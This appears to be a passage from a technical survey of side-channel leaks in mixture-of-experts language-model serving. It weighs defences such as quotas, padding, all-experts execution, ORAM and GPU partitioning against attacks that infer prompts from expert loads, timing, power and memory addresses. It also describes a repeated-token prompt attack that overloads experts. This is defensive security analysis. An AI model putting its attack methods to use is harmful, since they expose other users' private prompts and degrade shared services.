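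Real routing is uneven, so more experts sit idle and balancing adds more weight reads than the table indicates. In *SlimWise*, Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026) measured a Qwen model that picks 8 of 256 experts per token. At a batch size of 64, it read about 75% of its expert weights per step, while the formula predicts 87%. Reading the rest would increase weight reads by a third. At the largest batch size they tested, the model read nearly all its expert weights. *XShare* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 62% of experts at a batch size of 32 to 95% at 64.

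The gap can be wider for smaller batches. Oncescu and colleagues capped batches of Qwen3-30B at 16 requests. The formula gives 82 active experts for a full batch, but they recorded an average of 48.8, partly because the batches weren't always full. An MoE layer took 175.7 microseconds on average. Rerouting tokens to experts already activated by other tokens reduced the averages to 25.1 experts and 106.8 microseconds, so each expert added about 2.9 microseconds. At that rate, a layer using all 128 experts would take roughly 406 microseconds, or 2.3 times the original average. This estimate goes well beyond the averages they measured, but they found an almost perfectly linear relationship between the number of active experts and the time taken, as did *BASE* (2026) for three model designs with 4 to 32 experts.

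Batches are often small in practice. *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (Li, Wang and So, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than twenty tokens are in flight for 60–70% of machine time. A server that runs all experts would slow down most when it has few users. It could wait to collect a larger batch, but that would delay responses.

When the experts are on different GPUs, running all of them also requires sending every token to every GPU. With 64 GPUs and 8 experts per token, that could require eight times as many copies, even if each GPU receives only one copy of each token. Li and colleagues report that sending tokens out and collecting the results already takes 487 microseconds per layer on 64 GPUs, part of which is a fixed delay. The single-GPU figures don't include this communication time.

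Balancing also conflicts with the newest methods of speeding up decoding, which use fewer experts. The rerouting by Oncescu and colleagues cut the time spent in Qwen3-30B's MoE layers by up to 39% without a significant loss of accuracy. A server that runs every expert gives up that gain. Permanently removing experts is easier to combine with balancing. Park and colleagues removed half of the 256 experts for decoding, kept all of them for prefill, and raised throughput by up to 1.81 times with little loss of accuracy after some retraining. Running all 128 remaining experts would require reading fewer weights than running the unprotected full model, which uses about 192 experts in a batch of 64.

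### How uneven loads are in prefill

In prefill, experts often have hundreds or thousands of tokens each, so running time depends mainly on the number of slots. The time added by layer-maximum padding therefore depends on how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average. *CRAFT*, by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, reports this ratio for DeepSeek-R1 on German documents. In one layer the busiest expert had about 2.5 times the average load, and in another more than 27 times. The model picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, so the ratio cannot exceed 32, and padding the second layer to its maximum would take almost as long as running every expert on every token. These figures are averages over thousands of batches, and the loads for a single prompt may be more uneven.

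A fixed quota may add less time than its number of slots suggests, because uneven loads already leave GPUs idle. *FreeBalance* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-30B on eight GPUs with 16 experts each and found that the busiest GPU had about twice the average load, so the others had to wait for it. A quota of twice the average load, which *CryptoMoE* recommends, would give every GPU about the same load as the busiest one had. The layer would take about as long as before, since the other GPUs would process dummy tokens instead of waiting.

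This comparison favours the quota, because a well-run server wouldn't leave the load so uneven. Chen and colleagues lowered the busiest GPU's load to about 1.37 times the average by moving experts. Compared with that server, the quota would add 46% to the expert work on the slowest GPU and would also drop some tokens.

Li and colleagues found even larger differences in decoding. The busiest GPU had 2.4 times the average load in a group of 16 and 4.2 times in a group of 64. They conclude that three-quarters of the larger group's time for expert work is wasted, but they assume that a GPU's running time is proportional to the number of tokens it processes. In small batches, running time depends more on the number of active experts, so the waste is probably smaller.

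### Overloading experts on purpose

Users can make the imbalance worse. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepetitionCurse*, sent models prompts that repeat a single token thousands of times. The router receives nearly identical inputs, so it repeatedly selects the same few experts. On eight GPUs, batches containing only such prompts increased the time to the first token of the answer by 20% to 148%, depending on the model.

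The team also recorded how much longer the expert computation took on the slowest GPU, which helps estimate how much dummy work would lengthen the wait in prefill. For DeepSeek-V2 Lite, 95% more expert time made the wait 20% longer, so doubling the expert time should add about 21%. Running all experts adds 9.7 times the original expert work, which would roughly triple the wait. The first two rows below are measurements and the last two are estimates made this way, all given as multiples of the normal value.

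| | DeepSeek-V2 Lite | Qwen3-30B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time under attack | 1.95 | 1.89 | 2.68 |
| Time to first token under attack | 1.20 | 1.22 | 2.48 |
| Time to first token, quota of twice the average | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Time to first token, all experts | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.6 |

The estimates assume that the GPUs had equal loads before the attack. They would be lower if the loads had been unequal. They also assume that the wait grows linearly, which is only roughly true. For Mixtral, the results with attack prompts in half of each batch suggest an estimate of 2.8 instead of 3.6 for running all experts.

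Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on commercial services. One service running Kimi-Linear took 14.6 seconds to respond to repetitive prompts and 2.1 seconds for normal ones, a sevenfold difference. The team's own tests of the same model on 32 GPUs showed an increase of only 63%, so something besides expert load probably contributed.

All-experts execution would stop this attack, because every prompt of a given length would already require the maximum computation. Layer-maximum padding would make the attack worse. Suppose half the tokens in a batch for DeepSeek-V2 Lite come from an attacker and all go to the same six experts. The software would have to pad the load on each of the 64 experts to at least half the tokens in the batch, or 5.3 times the average load. By the same estimate, everyone in the batch would wait about 90% longer, compared with the 10% that Huang and colleagues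 measured without padding.

### Fixed capacity and why software dropped it

MoE software once equalised expert load to run faster. Google's GShard (2020) and Switch Transformer (2021) gave every expert a fixed capacity, equal to the average load multiplied by a capacity factor. The hardware and compilers of the time worked best with fixed-size arrays, so the software padded empty places with dummy tokens and dropped surplus tokens. In the 8-token example, a capacity factor of 1.25 gives each expert 5 places. Expert 1 drops two tokens, and experts 3 and 4 receive two and four dummies. This amounts to a fixed quota, so an observer who counted the rows each expert processed would have learned nothing about the prompt.

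Developers had to choose between a low expert capacity that dropped tokens and a high one that wasted computation. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) argues that dropping tokens to maintain speed, whether or not they were informative, worked against specialisation. MegaBlocks (2022) avoided the choice by splitting the work into small blocks and giving each expert as many as it needed, so it dropped no tokens and did not have to pad every expert's batch to the same size.

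The usual method now is grouped matrix multiplication, which *SonicMoE* (2025) describes as a list of multiplications with a different number of tokens for each expert. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues use it in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) to train models without padding experts to a common capacity, but found that it doesn't always outperform padding.

Some padding remains because a GPU processes tokens in blocks called tiles. In an example from *RaMP* (2026), an expert with 8 tokens fills only a quarter of a 32-row tile. An expert with 30 tokens also takes one tile, so the GPU does the same arithmetic for both. Rounding up to whole tiles works like the buckets for running times, and a defender could fill the empty rows with dummy tokens with almost no extra computation.

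Some ordinary software already runs every expert. According to a comment in *GptOssExperts*, a benchmark of the reference code for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the GPU version processes all experts, which can cause small numerical differences from the CPU version. Because such code already exists, writing it is a smaller obstacle for a defender than accepting the slowdown or dropped tokens that led developers to stop padding.

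### Why moving experts doesn't hide the routing

Companies that serve MoE models balance the load on each GPU instead. In the 8-token example, suppose one GPU holds experts 1 and 2, with loads of 7 and 5, and another holds experts 3 and 4, with loads of 3 and 1. The first GPU has 12 tokens to process and the second has 4. If the operator puts experts 1 and 4 on one GPU and experts 2 and 3 on the other, each has 8. Choosing which GPU holds each expert is called expert placement. Operators can also use expert replication, which copies a busy expert to a second GPU so that the two copies can share its tokens.

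Both methods leave the router's choices unchanged, so the experts still have loads of 7, 5, 3 and 1. Anyone who can measure experts individually, as Ding and colleagues did, sees the same pattern. An observer who sees only the total for each GPU learns less, but the totals are equal only for prompts whose expert loads suit the placement. A prompt that gave the experts loads of 7, 1, 5 and 3 would put 10 tokens on one GPU and 6 on the other. Copying an expert splits its load, but an observer who can see every copy can add the parts together.

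Operators can't adjust the placement for every prompt, because moving weights takes time. Li and colleagues report that systems in use today change it at most every few minutes, and that DeepSeek does so every ten minutes for prefill. Between changes, the serving program vLLM chooses between copies of an expert by the token's position, and SGLang chooses at random. Copies also take up memory that the server needs for users' conversations. Zhao and colleagues therefore copied experts only in the layers that benefited most, which raised throughput by 14% on average over the standard method.

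Chen and colleagues' system moves experts much more often. It predicts the next layer's loads and swaps experts between GPUs while the model is computing attention. This reduced Qwen3-30B's average prefill time by 13.1% without changing any of the router's decisions. But which experts it swaps depends on the prompts being processed, so someone who can watch the traffic between the GPUs might gain a new side channel.

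Fu and colleagues' system changes the router's decisions by keeping each token's highest-ranked experts and steering its other choices towards less busy GPUs. This removed over 75% of the busiest GPU's excess load in prefill and lowered quality by less than one percentage point. It also makes a token's expert set depend partly on other users' tokens, which might obscure the pattern an attacker has learned. But the system balances load across GPUs rather than experts, and the user's text still directly determines the highest-ranked experts it keeps.

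## What equal load leaves visible, and the other defences on offer

Equal load does not hide which experts the router picked. When a model decodes a single answer, the active experts already do equal work, with one token each. Ding and colleagues still recovered most of the text by detecting which experts' weights the model had used.

### Hiding which experts a token uses

Quotas and padding can give every expert something to do, so the server reads all the weights whatever the prompt. But the addresses it reads tokens from can still reveal the routing. In the 8-token example with a quota of 4, expert 4 receives token 7 and three dummies. Software normally copies an expert's tokens out of a common list before running the expert. If it copies token 7 from that list and the dummies from somewhere else, anyone who sees the addresses can tell that expert 4 has one real token, and which one it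 is. An observer who watches all four experts learns 12 of the 16 assignments, all but the four that the quota dropped.

CryptoMoE avoids this by scanning the whole list of tokens for every slot, and an ordinary server could do the same for short prompts with fairly little extra computation. In the model that *CipherGenome* uses, an expert performs 3 · 3,072 · 8,192 multiplications per token, or about 75 million. Picking one token out of 1,024 by a full scan takes 1,024 · 3,072 multiplications, or about 3 million. One scan to fetch the token and another to return its result would add about 8% to the expert arithmetic, or about 33% with 4,096 tokens.

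All-experts execution needs no such scan, because every expert reads every token in order.

ORAM would let the server fetch only the selected experts while revealing only the number of fetches, but it seems to need more memory traffic than running every expert. If a server keeps the 64 experts of one DeepSeek-V2 Lite layer in a Path ORAM with 64 leaves and four records per node, each path has 7 nodes, so fetching one expert means reading 28 records and writing 28 back. A token needs six experts and therefore takes 168 reads and 168 writes, whereas running every expert in the layer takes 64 reads.

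The same is true of individual neurons. OPT-6.7b, the sparsest model that Jo and colleagues attacked, has 16,384 neurons in its first layer, of which about 240 are active for a typical token. Fetching those 240 through ORAM would take roughly 14,500 reads and as many writes, so the dense version, which reads each of the 16,384 neurons once, involves less traffic.

ORAM is most useful when a program needs very few records from a large collection. *Opal* (2026) uses it to store a personal assistant's memories on a disk that the host can watch, and notes that side channels inside the GPU remain. Overheads vary widely even for storage. *BOLT* (2025) reports that padding every lookup in an oblivious key-value store to the worst case can slow queries more than 2,000-fold. *Cloak* (2026) makes the visible accesses follow a fixed distribution and reports overheads as low as 1.1 times on real storage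 traces. Nobody appears to have tried either design on expert weights.

### Dummy tokens that an observer can recognise

The simplest dummy token is a row of zeros, which some software and hardware would skip. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) gives the ideal speed of hardware that skips zeros as

$$f_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{f_{\text{dense}}}{1-\rho}$$

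where $\rho$ is the share of zeros. With layer-maximum padding, 12 of the 28 slots in the 8-token example are dummies. Ideal zero-skipping hardware would finish in 16/28 of the time, exactly as if nobody had padded the layer. Expert 4, with one real token and six dummies, would take a seventh as long as expert 1. GPUs struggle to skip scattered zeros because their threads run in lockstep, but a dummy token is a whole row of zeros, which software can leave out easily.

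Even a GPU that skips nothing draws less power for some inputs. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022) multiplied large matrices on an Nvidia A100. According to a review by Tao and colleagues, random values drew 67% more power than constant ones and ran about 4% slower. The power depended less on the values than on how much they changed from one row or column to the next, so a block of identical dummies would stand out even if they weren't zeros. Tao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which power changed by almost 40% while the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds, so a dummy could pass a timing test and still be obvious to someone measuring power.

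Replacing the dummy work with a pause is no better. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (*GATEBLEED*, 2025) inferred MoE routing from power gating, in which a chip switches off a unit it isn't using. If the server waits instead of computing, the unit may switch off, and the next multiplication will then start late.

A convincing dummy token needs the same number format and code path as a real one, and values that vary as much between neighbouring rows but don't depend on the prompt. The program should apply the zero weight only after the expert has finished, and must use the result in a way that stops the compiler from removing the calculation. Tokens recorded at the same layer while the model processed public text would probably work. CryptoMoE uses other tokens from the same prompt, which look realistic, but a short prompt may leave several copies of one token side by side.

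A developer could test the dummies with two prompts whose loads are 7, 5, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 5, 7, both padded to 7. Expert 1 processes no dummies for the first prompt and six for the second. The developer would run the two in random order, record expert 1's running time and energy, and compare the results with Welch's $t$-test. If dummies change the energy by 1% and the noise has a standard deviation of 5%, about 1,000 runs of each prompt should reveal the difference. A change of 0.1% would take about 100,000 runs of each. The developer should compare the spread as well as the average, because dummies may use the right amount of energy on average but vary too little. Dummies that pass are still vulnerable to the safe-error attack.

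### Leaks from the real data

Even with perfect dummies, power consumption would vary with the real tokens. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the RankCast team) tested this on models that compress part of the conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers, called a recurrent state. The researchers programmed a small chip to read parts of this state with the same operations in the same order, whatever the state contained.

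The researchers used the chip's power consumption to identify which of four private facts the state contained for 51 of 64 people, and which of four secret words it contained for 42. Guessing would get about 16 right in each case. When they fed the chip public data instead, the same method got 18 and 15 right. None of the 64 people had been in the training data.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The chip ran at only 10 MHz, did one multiplication at a time and repeated each small step 64 times, and the team averaged many runs. A GPU doing thousands of multiplications at once would be much harder to read. But the work was already equal, so equalising it would not remove this leak.

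### Prompt and answer length

Even when a model runs every expert on every token, its running time grows with the number of tokens. Gu, Levine and colleagues (*Behind Bars*, 2026) measured answer length on an H100 GPU divided with Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG), which gives each tenant separate processors, cache and memory. Starting a kernel in one partition slowed a certain type of memory read in another by about 0.7%. The attacker timed these reads to detect when the victim's model moved from prefill to decoding and when it stopped.

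For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo, a small dense model, this gave the exact length 97.4% of the time. *PAGE404* (2026) used a different leak between partitions to estimate the number of tokens to within 4.6 on average. Lengths can reveal the kind of task, since summarisation has a long prompt and a short answer. Balancing may make lengths easier to measure, because it makes the time per token more uniform.

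A provider could round answer lengths up, as with the buckets for running times. With a maximum of 4,096 tokens and steps of 256, an observer sees one of 16 lengths and learns at most 4 bits instead of 12. A 130-token answer would take as long as one of 256 tokens. If the service streams the answer, packet sizes and timings also leak information. Microsoft tested random padding, token grouping and extra packets against this attack in its Whisper Leak study, and each weakened the attack without stopping it.

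### Separating the tenants

Giving each customer a separate machine prevents other customers from watching its caches or counters, without dummy work or any change to the model's answers. It doesn't stop the machine's operator from watching them. It also keeps batches small, which increases the overhead of balancing.

Partitioning a GPU adds less overhead, and Nvidia's documentation for its confidential-computing technology describes cache side channels as mitigated. Gu and colleagues showed that the cache partitions still affect each other. They couldn't test partitions with confidential computing switched on because Nvidia had not yet released a driver that supports both. On the older A100, starting a kernel does not cause the slowdown, so their attack on language models fails there.

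Fu and colleagues found another way to observe a partitioned A100. They ran Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, an MoE model with 40 layers that picks six experts per token. Each batch contained 15 copies of a public conversation and one private one, and the model processed the same eight public tokens in all of them. A batch of 16 public copies required 40 · 8 · 6 = 1,920 expert jobs. The private conversation added a job whenever it used an expert that the public ones did not. In one set of tests, it added 209 to 465 jobs, which made the batch take longer. An ordinary user account outside the partition could tell from the power reading for the whole GPU when the work ended.

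The team used these delays to estimate the age of the person who had written the private text. Their average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median. In that test, only the recurrent state came from the private text. When the service kept the whole private conversation in its usual form, the error was 9.6 years. The leak is weak, and the first test took more than five minutes of repeated processing per person, but it shows that routing can remain visible across a partition. Running every expert would keep the number of jobs constant and should remove this signal. Fu and colleagues also report that the *Behind Bars* attack distinguished MoE prompts of equal length.

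### Restricting counters and timers

Blocking access to performance counters adds almost no overhead and would close the most accurate load channel that Ding and colleagues found. Similar restrictions already exist for power readings. Linux restricted access to processor power readings after the PLATYPUS attack used them to recover cryptographic keys, and Nvidia recommended switching off power and temperature readings on partitioned GPUs after Energon. Fu and colleagues could still read the whole GPU's power from inside a small partition on their own server, so the recommendation protects only operators who follow it.

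Attackers can often get around disabled counters by measuring running time instead. Gu and colleagues first noticed the interference between partitions in Nvidia's profiler, but secure systems disable the profiler, so they looked for an instruction whose running time revealed the same interference. Ding and colleagues also suggest restricting high-resolution timers and the system call that their processor attack uses to push weights out of memory. Neither restriction would stop a host that controls the operating system.

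### Spreading experts over machines

If a model's 64 experts are split evenly across eight GPUs, someone who can observe one GPU sees only eight experts. Companies already run large models this way, so the protection requires nothing extra. However, tokens must travel between the GPUs, and the amount of traffic depends on the load. *NVBleed* (2025) found that ordinary users could read counters for Nvidia's links between GPUs, and demonstrated attacks on a local server and on Google's cloud. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) identified applications from congestion on these links, without special permissions, so blocking the counters would not be enough. Neither paper recovered a prompt.

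The owner of one machine can learn far more if the tokens arrive unencrypted. In the *CipherGenome* experiments, a server running a single expert in the first layer recovered 99.8% of the genetic tokens it received. In later layers, the figure was 42% to 74%. Nuriyev and Kulp add that when each expert has its own device, an observer may only need to see which device is busy.

### Changing the routing or the experts

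The remaining proposals make the observations harder to interpret. Running the experts in random order defends against someone who times them one after another. In the 8-token example, that observer would see durations for 7, 5, 3 and 1 tokens without knowing which expert each belonged to. Without the order, the 489 possible sets of loads reduce to 33, so one layer can leak at most 5.0 bits instead of 8.9. Anyone who sees memory addresses can still tell the experts apart by where their weights are stored.

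Noisy routing makes the choice of experts itself less predictable, so it affects every observer, including anyone who reads the server's logs. It also sends some tokens to less suitable experts. In the earlier example of four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, suppose the router draws two different experts at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores. It would still pick experts 1 and 2 about 63% of the time. In the other 37% of cases, the token would lose at least one of its two best experts. An attacker could still combine evidence from many layers, and Nuriyev and Kulp's noise test suggests that the leak would shrink but persist. They added noise only to the attacker's observations, so the test did not measure the loss of quality.

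The operator could relabel the experts by shuffling their positions in memory and adjusting the router to match. The model's answers would stay the same, but a decoder the attacker had already trained would become useless. However, a fixed arrangement has the same weakness as shuffled neuron weights, because an attacker who can send prompts could learn it. If the model is public, the attacker can calculate which tokens of a known text each expert should process, then look for the position with that pattern. If the router in DeepSeek-V2 Lite chose experts evenly and at random, 60 known tokens would give all 64 experts in a layer different patterns about 98% of the time.

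The operator would therefore have to reshuffle the experts for almost every request. In each layer, moving 64 experts takes 64 reads and 64 writes, which adds only about 11% to the 1,200 expert reads that a 200-token answer already needs. However, a server that handles overlapping requests has no natural break between them in which to reshuffle, and an observer could follow the experts to their new positions unless the program also hid the moves.

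Using fewer, more general experts reduces what each choice can reveal, which may partly explain why TinyMixtral leaked less than the larger models. Ding and colleagues warn that general experts may do worse on specific kinds of problem. The unpadded loads in *CipherGenome* showed that eight experts per layer are still enough for a serious leak.

### The defences compared

The table shows what each observer could still learn. E marks an experiment on an MoE model, and A marks an argument from how the defence works or from experiments on other programs. The quota applies separately to each request, and both quotas and padding include idle experts. The time columns assume realistic dummies. One E cell is based on an experiment in which repetitive prompts slowed models trained with balancing losses. Another is based on *CipherGenome*, which measured job sizes, and these largely determine the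 time per expert.

| Defence | Total time | Time per expert | Memory addresses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing losses | Uneven routing (E) | Expert loads (E) | Expert sets (E) | Uneven routing (A) |
| Quota | Length (A) | Length (A) | Most expert sets, unless the program scans all tokens (A) | Poor dummies, data values (A) |
| Layer-maximum padding | Length, busiest load (A) | Busiest load (E) | Expert sets, unless the program scans all tokens (A) | Poor dummies, data values (A) |
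| All-experts execution | Length (A) | Length (A) | Length (A) | Data values (A) |
| ORAM for expert weights | Number of fetches (A) | Loads in prefill, without the experts' identities (A) | Number of fetches (A) | Data values (A) |
| Isolation in a GPU partition | Length, some routing (E) | Possibly some loads, through kernel launches (A) | Nothing for other tenants, expert sets for the host (A) | Number of active experts (E) |
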